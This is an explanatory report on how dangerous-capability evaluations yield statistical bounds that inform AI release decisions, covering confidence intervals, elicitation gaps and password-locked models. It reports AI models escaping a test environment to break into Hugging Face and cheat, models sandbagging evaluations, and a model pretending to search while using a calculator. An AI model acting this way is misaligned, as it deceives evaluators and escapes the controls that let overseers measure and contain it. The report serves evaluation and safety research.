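# Using bounded capability estimates to decide whether to release an AI model

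## What an evaluation can and cannot bound

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause a particular serious harm or help someone else cause it. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers run them before releasing a model, and some governments run their own. The results inform the decision whether to release the model as it is, release it with stronger safeguards, or hold it back. Safeguards include filters on the model's answers, checks on who may use it, and protection against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

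*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that how dangerous a model's skills are depends on how much closer they bring a particular person or group to a particular harm, given the knowledge, money and equipment they already have. Two studies it describes show how much the result depends on the choice of test. In one, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages.

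### If-then commitments

Most of the rules that tie such tests to release are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until specified protections are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough to give that person a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The protections for such a model must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice, and must make terrorists highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept the commitment, because those who think it is far off expect to pay for little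 beyond the tests.

The level of dangerous ability named in the "if" is a capability threshold, at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did.

METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The three policies differed in how firmly they committed the company to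 a specific response when a model reached a given capability level. Anthropic attached a defined set of safeguards to each of its nearer "AI Safety Levels". OpenAI graded models from low to critical and promised to release only those rated medium or below with their safeguards in place. Google DeepMind left the choice of safeguards to be decided case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

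The policies keep changing. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund recount its reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that a company that slows down alone just falls behind less careful ones. By August, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

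### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network during an evaluation, it has shown that it can, and no number of later failures will change that. The result can be challenged only by finding a fault in the test. For example, the model may have memorised the solution from its training data, or it may have cheated. Cheating can itself reveal a capability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way doesn't measure how well the models could do the tasks OpenAI had set, but the break-in proves that they could get into a real company's systems.

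A model that fails a test might have succeeded on the next attempt, with more time, or with instructions written by a more skilled person. It might also have succeeded after further training on similar problems, or with better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task. Evaluators try to rule out these possibilities through elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, but they cannot try everything, and the techniques improve after the test. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

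A model might also underperform on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains mathematically why this is so hard to rule out. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can work out which answers the evaluator would expect from a weaker model, and give those. A model that draws coarser distinctions cannot pretend to draw finer ones, because it must give the same answer to any two questions it cannot tell apart. An evaluator who sees only behaviour therefore cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, however thorough the testing. The proof does not show whether any given model could or would produce such an imitation. But an argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model did its best. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) lists this assumption among the foundations of what safety researchers call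 an inability argument.

Failed attempts to elicit a dangerous behaviour are still useful evidence. They count for much less than successes when the question is whether a model could ever do something, but this asymmetry can disappear when the question is how often the model does it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that 1 percent of prompts in a certain class produce a harmful answer with the hypothesis that only 0.5 percent do. A run of 520 prompts without a harmful answer shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A null result, meaning a test in which the model never did the dangerous thing, can therefore provide considerable evidence about frequent harms but almost none about rare ones. When the question is whether the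 model could ever do it, Kaur finds that a null result leaves the odds about where they were, however many prompts are used, while one reproduced success from a procedure with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 multiplies them by 100.

Failing a test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the test is easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about virology is unlikely to talk a novice through growing a virus, and the Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that most evaluations relied on this kind of reasoning. The argument no longer works once models pass the easier test. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, and Anthropic (2026) accepts that it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high either, because they are easier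 than the real task.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose evaluators maintain 100 well-defended practice networks, and a developer is deciding whether to release a hypothetical model called Larch. The developer's capability threshold is 20, meaning that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if a skilled attacker, using it with the best tools likely to exist, could break into 20 or more of the networks. Larch's true ability is the number of networks such an attacker could break into with it, an unknown number from 0 to 100.

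In testing, Larch breaks into 6 of 100 networks. This is a lower bound, the level of ability a model has demonstrated by doing the task. Larch might still be able to break into some of the other 94. To limit how many, the developer needs an upper bound, a level it argues the model's true ability does not exceed under stated assumptions. For example, it might assume that the evaluators' tools were nearly as good as anything an attacker will have within a year, and that Larch was not holding back. If the argument supports an upper bound of 14, which is below the threshold of 20, the developer can rule out the threshold. Ruling out a threshold means showing to a stated standard of evidence (often a confidence level) that the model is below it.

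If Larch had broken into 27 networks, the whole range would be above the threshold, which would be clear without an upper bound. The result is harder to interpret if Larch breaks into 11 networks and the developer can defend an upper bound of 26, because the range then extends both below and above the threshold. Larch's true number may be 12 or 25, so the tests have neither shown the danger nor ruled it out.

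### The two errors

Suppose that, in the awkward case, the developer's best estimate of Larch's true ability is 16. A colleague who trusts the testing more thinks an upper bound of 26 is too cautious and proposes 18. A bound of 18 is tight, meaning close to the best estimate, while 26 is conservative, meaning well above it. The developer would release Larch without the stronger safeguards if it adopted 18, but not if it kept 26.

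Either choice can be wrong. If Larch can actually break into 23 networks, the tight bound has led to a false clearance, because the developer has treated the model as below a threshold it has crossed. If the true number is 15, the conservative bound has led to a needless restriction, because the model was below the threshold.

Changing the upper bound can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose ten models have exactly Larch's test results, and three of them could really break into 20 or more networks. An upper bound of 18 clears all ten, three of them falsely, while an upper bound of 26 restricts all ten, seven of them needlessly. No shared bound can separate the three from the seven. To do that, the developer needs better evidence, which would give the ten models different ranges.

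A needless restriction does harm, especially in cybersecurity, because the skill that helps an attacker find a weakness in a system also helps the system's owner find it. CSIS notes that the AI systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

### Who has to prove what

A release rule must cover cases where the range straddles the threshold. A developer can restrict a model only once someone has shown the danger, so that the decision depends on the lower bound, or restrict it until someone has ruled the danger out, so that the decision depends on the upper bound. The table applies both rules to Larch, with "release" meaning release without the stronger safeguards.

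| Networks broken into | Upper bound | Restrict once danger is shown | Restrict until danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | Release | Release |
| 11 | 18 (tight) | Release | Release |
| 11 | 26 (conservative) | Release | Restrict |
| 27 | Not needed | Restrict | Restrict |

The gates differ in only one row, but they also assign the burden of proof to different people. If a restriction requires proof of danger, whoever wants the restriction, perhaps a regulator or the company's own safety staff, must provide that proof. If they find nothing, the model is released, so a shallow test serves the developer as well as a thorough one. When release instead requires ruling out the danger, that task falls to whoever wants to release the model, and a shallow test hurts their case because it cannot support a low upper bound.

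Company policies differ in what an evaluation must show. Amazon's framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee explained that in practice the company uses a "yellow line", the score past which it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

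OpenAI's 2025 framework is harder to classify. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and may decide that a model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study. In practice, the company has tended to require that danger be ruled out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company tightened controls on Astra, a model still in development, because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the highest cyber threshold. It had not found that Astra had done so.

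The burden of proof can also shift partway through a decision. According to METR, once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, the company releases it externally only after an internal body judges its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. At that stage, whoever wants to release the model must prove that the safeguards work, regardless of who had the burden of proof on capability.

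Nobody can apply the stricter gate literally. Carnegie Endowment expects that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and Mahran's result gives one reason why. A developer that insisted on certainty would release nothing, so the gate needs a lower standard of evidence. Under the company frameworks, the developer usually chooses that standard, and it also trains the model and runs most of the tests. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy was its own incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Where release depends on an upper bound, the same incentive applies to every assumption behind the bound.

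## Calculating an upper bound from failed attempts

The simplest upper bound comes from having a model try one dangerous task many times and counting the successes. The bound applies to the model's success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if evaluators kept testing indefinitely under the same conditions. Suppose Larch tries to break into a single practice network 30 times, starting afresh each time, and always fails. Its estimated success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would also fail all 30 about three times in four.

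### From a clean run to a number

If the true success rate is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For 30 attempts, that probability is 21 percent if p is 5 percent, and 4 percent if p is 10 percent. Evaluators who see 30 failures in 30 attempts therefore have good reason to doubt that p is 10 percent, but much less reason to doubt that it is 5 percent.

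To get a bound, they have to decide how improbable a clean run must be before they reject the rate that would have produced it. The confidence level states that decision. At 95 percent confidence, evaluators reject every rate at which a clean run would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which it would occur exactly 5 percent of the time. It solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence, so

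upper bound = 1 − (1 − confidence)^(1/n).

For Larch, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 percent. With the same 30 failures, the bound is 7.4 percent at 90 percent confidence and 14.2 percent at 99 percent, so a developer can lower or raise the bound by changing the confidence level, without running new attempts.

A 95 percent confidence level means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, their bounds would fall below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time, whatever that rate was. The probability that Larch's rate is below 9.5 percent need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

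A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the 95 percent bound is roughly 3/n, and halving it takes about twice as many trials. The rule gives 10 percent for Larch. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. Kaur also applies the exact formula to the sizes of two public test sets. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and no harmful answers in 520 gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent. For the 2,100 questions in one version of SafetyBench, the bound would be 0.14 percent.

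After only one failed attempt, the 95 percent upper bound is 95 percent. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows that a single clean run can be weak evidence that a model will not cause damage. Khurdi had nine models repeatedly carry out office tasks on business databases, and compared each database before and after to find unauthorised changes that could not be undone. No task caused damage on every run. In the development phase, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes caused damage, and a single run of these was clean 80 percent of the time on average. In the later confirmatory phase, the average was 58 percent, based on only five combinations.

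### When some attempts succeed

If the model succeeds k times in n attempts, evaluators can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper end follows the same reasoning as before. It is the rate at which k or fewer successes would occur with a probability of only 1 − confidence:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − confidence.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. When k is zero, only the first term remains and the equation reduces to the earlier one. For other values of k, software computes the upper bound as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which k or more successes would be as improbable as k or fewer are at the upper end, and it is zero when the model never succeeds. A two-sided 95 percent interval splits the 5 percent between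 its ends, so its upper end is more conservative than a one-sided bound. For 0 successes in 520 attempts, the upper end is 0.71 percent, while the one-sided bound is 0.57 percent.

More trials can tighten the bound at the same confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists upper bounds at 90 percent confidence for an observed rate of 10 percent: 17.8 percent for 5 events in 50 trials, 15.0 percent for 10 in 100, and 13.3 percent for 20 in 200.

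### How many clean trials are enough

Evaluators can use the same equation to decide how many trials to run. Kaur uses the term false certification for a clean result from a model that has a given harm rate. If that rate is above the developer's limit and the developer clears every model with a clean result, false certification leads to false clearance. The table gives Kaur's figures. Its last column uses a stricter standard, under which a clean result must shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate half the given one.

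| True rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts | Trials to hold that chance below 5% | Trials to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The odds shift by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the higher rate is true divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. For n clean trials, this is [(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]^n. The ratio approaches 1 as both rates approach zero, so a clean run provides little evidence about rare harms. A result that includes a harmful answer can still favour the lower rate. If the choice is between 1 percent and 0.5 percent, one harmful answer in 520 trials favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because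 the higher rate would be expected to produce about five.

With a fixed budget, even a perfect record provides little evidence about harm rates below a certain level. Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and requires the results only to double the odds in favour of the halved rate. Even a perfect record cannot do this if the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. How large a shift a developer should require depends on its loss ratio, which is the loss from a false clearance relative to the loss from a needless restriction. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of weapons-related harm is this rare, since nobody has measured those rates well.

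The limit of 100,000 looks too low for short answers that another model can grade. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. With that many trials, the floor from Kaur's formula is about one in 500,000. But 100,000 trials would be far too many for tasks like breaking into a network, where one attempt can take an AI agent hours.

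A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can avoid the floor. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that a skilled red team trying to provoke the harmful behaviour would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators would have to run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the answers to the earlier ones.

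Readers can't do any of these calculations without the counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI companies published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

### Testing a rate against a limit

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the same problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators assume that the model's success rate is at or above a limit and reject that assumption only if the results would be improbable at that limit, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. At 95 percent confidence, the test clears a model exactly when the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its success rate is below the limit.

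Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the test to published evaluations and find that several widely cited ones are underpowered, with too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. For example, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent, so no result from ten attempts can support a policy claim that requires a rate below 1 percent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a way to use fewer trials. If evaluators recalculate an ordinary bound after every attempt and stop when they like the result, their chance of being wrong can exceed what the confidence level allows. The sequential probability ratio test lets them check after every attempt without this problem. Suppose the limit for Larch is 10 percent, and the evaluators compare it with a harmless rate of 2 percent. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 2 percent by 0.98/0.90,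 or about 1.09, and each success divides it by 5. They clear Larch when the ratio reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false clearance to at most 5 percent however often they check. Thirty-six failures in a row would be enough, and one success along the way would require 19 more failures. A second boundary ends the test early when the evidence suggests the model is dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, though some runs will be longer.

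A developer that tests ten capabilities at 95 percent confidence accepts a 5 percent risk of error on each. If the model were exactly at the limit for all ten, and the tests were independent, it would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each capability needs 99.5 percent confidence, and ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which ranks the results and applies a less strict cut-off to each successive one.

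Williams and colleagues used a correction of this kind when they looked for new misbehaviour in 700,000 samples. By the rule of three, a behaviour with no occurrences would have a rate below about one in 233,000. But they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours, and they trusted their automated audit to notice a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times. These allowances raised the smallest rate they could rule out to 0.00286 percent, or one in 35,000. Most of the increase comes from the second allowance, because a behaviour has to be much more common to be almost certain to occur ten times.

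### Related attempts

All the formulas so far assume independent trials. Test sets often consist of a few dozen prompts, each reworded several times. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version gives evaluators less information than the first.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. The correlation is 0 if answers within a family are no more alike than answers from different families, and 1 if answers within a family are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 520 prompts in families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. The upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent.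 With families of 25, the effective sample size is only 153 and the bound is about 1.9 percent. Kaur treats such adjusted bounds as a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family.

The right correlation may be higher than 0.1. Khurdi measured 0.21 for damage across repeated runs of the same tasks, and cites 0.48 for task scores in ClawsBench, another test of AI agents. With 520 trials in groups of 10, a correlation of 0.21 would leave the equivalent of about 180 independent trials, and 0.48 would leave about 98. Repeated runs of one task probably resemble each other more than reworded prompts do, so these correlations may be too high for ordinary prompt sets.

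What the evaluators count also matters. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

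Evaluators could avoid the correlation by sampling one answer to each of many unrelated prompts, but they would then miss harmful answers that a prompt produces only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

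### Test prompts unlike real use

An upper bound applies only to the kind of prompt that the evaluators sampled. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks, because ordinary users seldom attempt attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

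Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. When Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, was asked about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective paraphrase. Testing only the original wording would not have revealed this higher risk, however many harmless answers it produced.

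Williams and colleagues tried to close the gap by sampling from real use. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. These simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

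Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 percent of the time. Its estimates of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the live system. A confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for this kind of error. The method also does not cover determined attackers unless they were already present in the earlier traffic.

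### Rare failures and millions of attempts

If a model receives n requests, each with probability p of producing a harmful answer, it will give about n × p harmful answers. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million requests a day, a rate of one in a million means one harmful answer a day on average. At the same volume, the 0.57 percent bound from 520 prompts that produced no harmful answers would allow up to about 5,700 a day. To lower the bound to one in a million by direct sampling, evaluators would need about three million trials with no harmful answers.

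For a task with several steps, the number of attempts matters even more if the attacker can keep the progress from earlier attempts. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided a task into four steps and ran two Gemini models ten times from a prepared starting point at each step. Each model failed all 40 times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used those failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before the upper bound on its chance of finishing the task, at 97.5 percent confidence, passed 1 percent. They counted each try at a single step as one attempt. The number is at least 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted calculation, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps each step it has completed.

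The gap is so wide because, while success remains rare, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts in the first case and to the fourth power of that number in the second. An attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it when the next step fails, so the lower figure will often be the relevant one in cybersecurity. Even that figure depends on assumptions that the tests did not check. One is that the agent's chance of success at each step, whatever has happened before, is no higher in real use than from the prepared starting points. A hidden factor that lets the agent pass one step may let it pass all four, in which case multiplying the four small probabilities gives a bound that is far too low.

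Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to a particular prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching results, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used small models and single replies.

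Measuring individual prompts doesn't cover the prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to untested prompts by using how close failed attempts came to success. For each test prompt, they compute an elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score represents roughly the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents roughly the worst in 100. The top scores tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, as extreme value statistics would predict. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000.

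Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 percent were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

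A forecast like this is a best estimate with no confidence level, so a developer would have to add a margin before using it as an upper bound. It also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

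One cause they identify is a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. If a model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from the common prompts alone can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. They tried it on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and warn that a model trained this way may learn to score better without becoming safer.

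## Allowing for ability that the tests did not bring out

A statistical bound covers only the procedure that evaluators ran. If Larch fails all 30 attempts on a practice network, the bound of 9.5 percent applies to Larch with those instructions, those tools and that time limit. If a user later gives Larch better hacking software, its success rate may differ, and more trials under the old conditions would not measure the new rate.

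The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators got a model to do and what someone could get it to do later. When Larch broke into 11 of 100 networks, the developer had to choose between an upper bound of 18, which allows for a gap of seven networks, and one of 26, which allows for a gap of fifteen.

### How evaluators try to close the gap

Evaluators cannot test a model with tools that nobody has built yet, so they try to compensate by giving themselves advantages that most later users will lack.

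One advantage is access to a version of the model that does not refuse. A model trained to decline dangerous requests can score zero on a test it is able to pass. When OpenAI gave its gpt-oss model written questions about biological threats, the release version refused them all, while a version trained to comply, and then trained further on biology, beat the human experts' score.

Tools and scaffolding are another advantage. A model that can search the web, run programs and keep notes can finish tasks that it would fail from memory alone.

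Evaluators can also let the model try many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. How much this helps a real attacker depends on whether they can recognise a success. A break-in that works is obvious at once, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may learn of the fault only weeks later, if at all.

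Further training on the kind of task being tested is usually the most powerful method of bringing out a model's ability. It changes the model itself, so most outside users cannot do it unless the developer releases the weights or offers training as a service.

OpenAI asks its evaluators to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from a model. They use the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding. If the company plans to release the weights, they also train the model further. Since OpenAI regards even the resulting estimate as a lower bound, it also watches for new techniques and repeats its assessments as needed.

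In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much a model can be improved after its original training. They reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most techniques, it would have needed more than five times as much, and for some, more than twenty times. Some techniques required further training, which typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. On those figures, someone who spent under $1 million on a model that cost $100 million to train might get the performance of a $500 million model on some tasks.

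The gains varied from task to task, and the estimates came from existing results instead of new experiments. The estimates also date from a time when developers left many of these improvements for others to find. Developers now build tool use and long reasoning into models before release, which may leave less for later users to add. But a developer that relied on its own first test in 2023 could have underestimated its model's ability by the equivalent of a generation.

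### Abilities hidden on purpose

When evaluators fail to get an ability out of a model, they usually can't tell whether the model has it. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure what the model is able to do with the password, and check how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers without it.

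Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task often restored the full ability. It could also restore other locked abilities, even those with different passwords. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, without demonstrations, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) still often worked but was less dependable. This matters most for abilities beyond those of any human expert, because nobody can write the demonstrations.

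This success depended partly on the kind of lock. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a tougher one in *The Elicitation Game* by disrupting the model's internal activity when the password was absent. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, did not. On coding tasks, only further training recovered the ability from the models with the new lock. An evaluator who had tried only prompting and steering would have set the upper bound on those models' coding ability too low.

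Telling which models are deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder still. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a team of testers had to separate models trained to sandbag from ordinary ones. In the first phase, the testers read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so improvement is not a reliable sign of sandbagging. This matters less for an upper bound, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform, not why it performed worse before.

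Work in 2026 has looked inside the models for the mechanism that suppresses the ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes changes to a model's internal activity that bring out a withheld ability. Making these changes requires access to the weights, and evaluators with that access can already recover the ability by further training. Knowing how to make the changes could also help someone train a model to resist them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites earlier research which found that detectors that read a model's internal activity work differently from model to model and do not carry over well from one type of deception to another.

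All these experiments suggest that further training brings out more ability than cleverer prompts do. They also suggest that an outside tester who can only send messages to a model should allow for more undetected ability than a developer who can retrain it.

### Bounding gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose weights anyone could download. Because a user can train such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, testing how often the finished models refused would not have bounded the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release.

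The researchers began by describing an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who can collect specialised data but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained it further in each field with OpenAI's own methods, giving it access to tools such as a web browser. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from that threshold and a little more training was unlikely to help it reach it.

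They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. If gpt-oss scored no better than o3 after all this training, it was probably below the threshold too. For biology only, they also compared the results with those of the best open-weight models of the time, to find out how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

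| Test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
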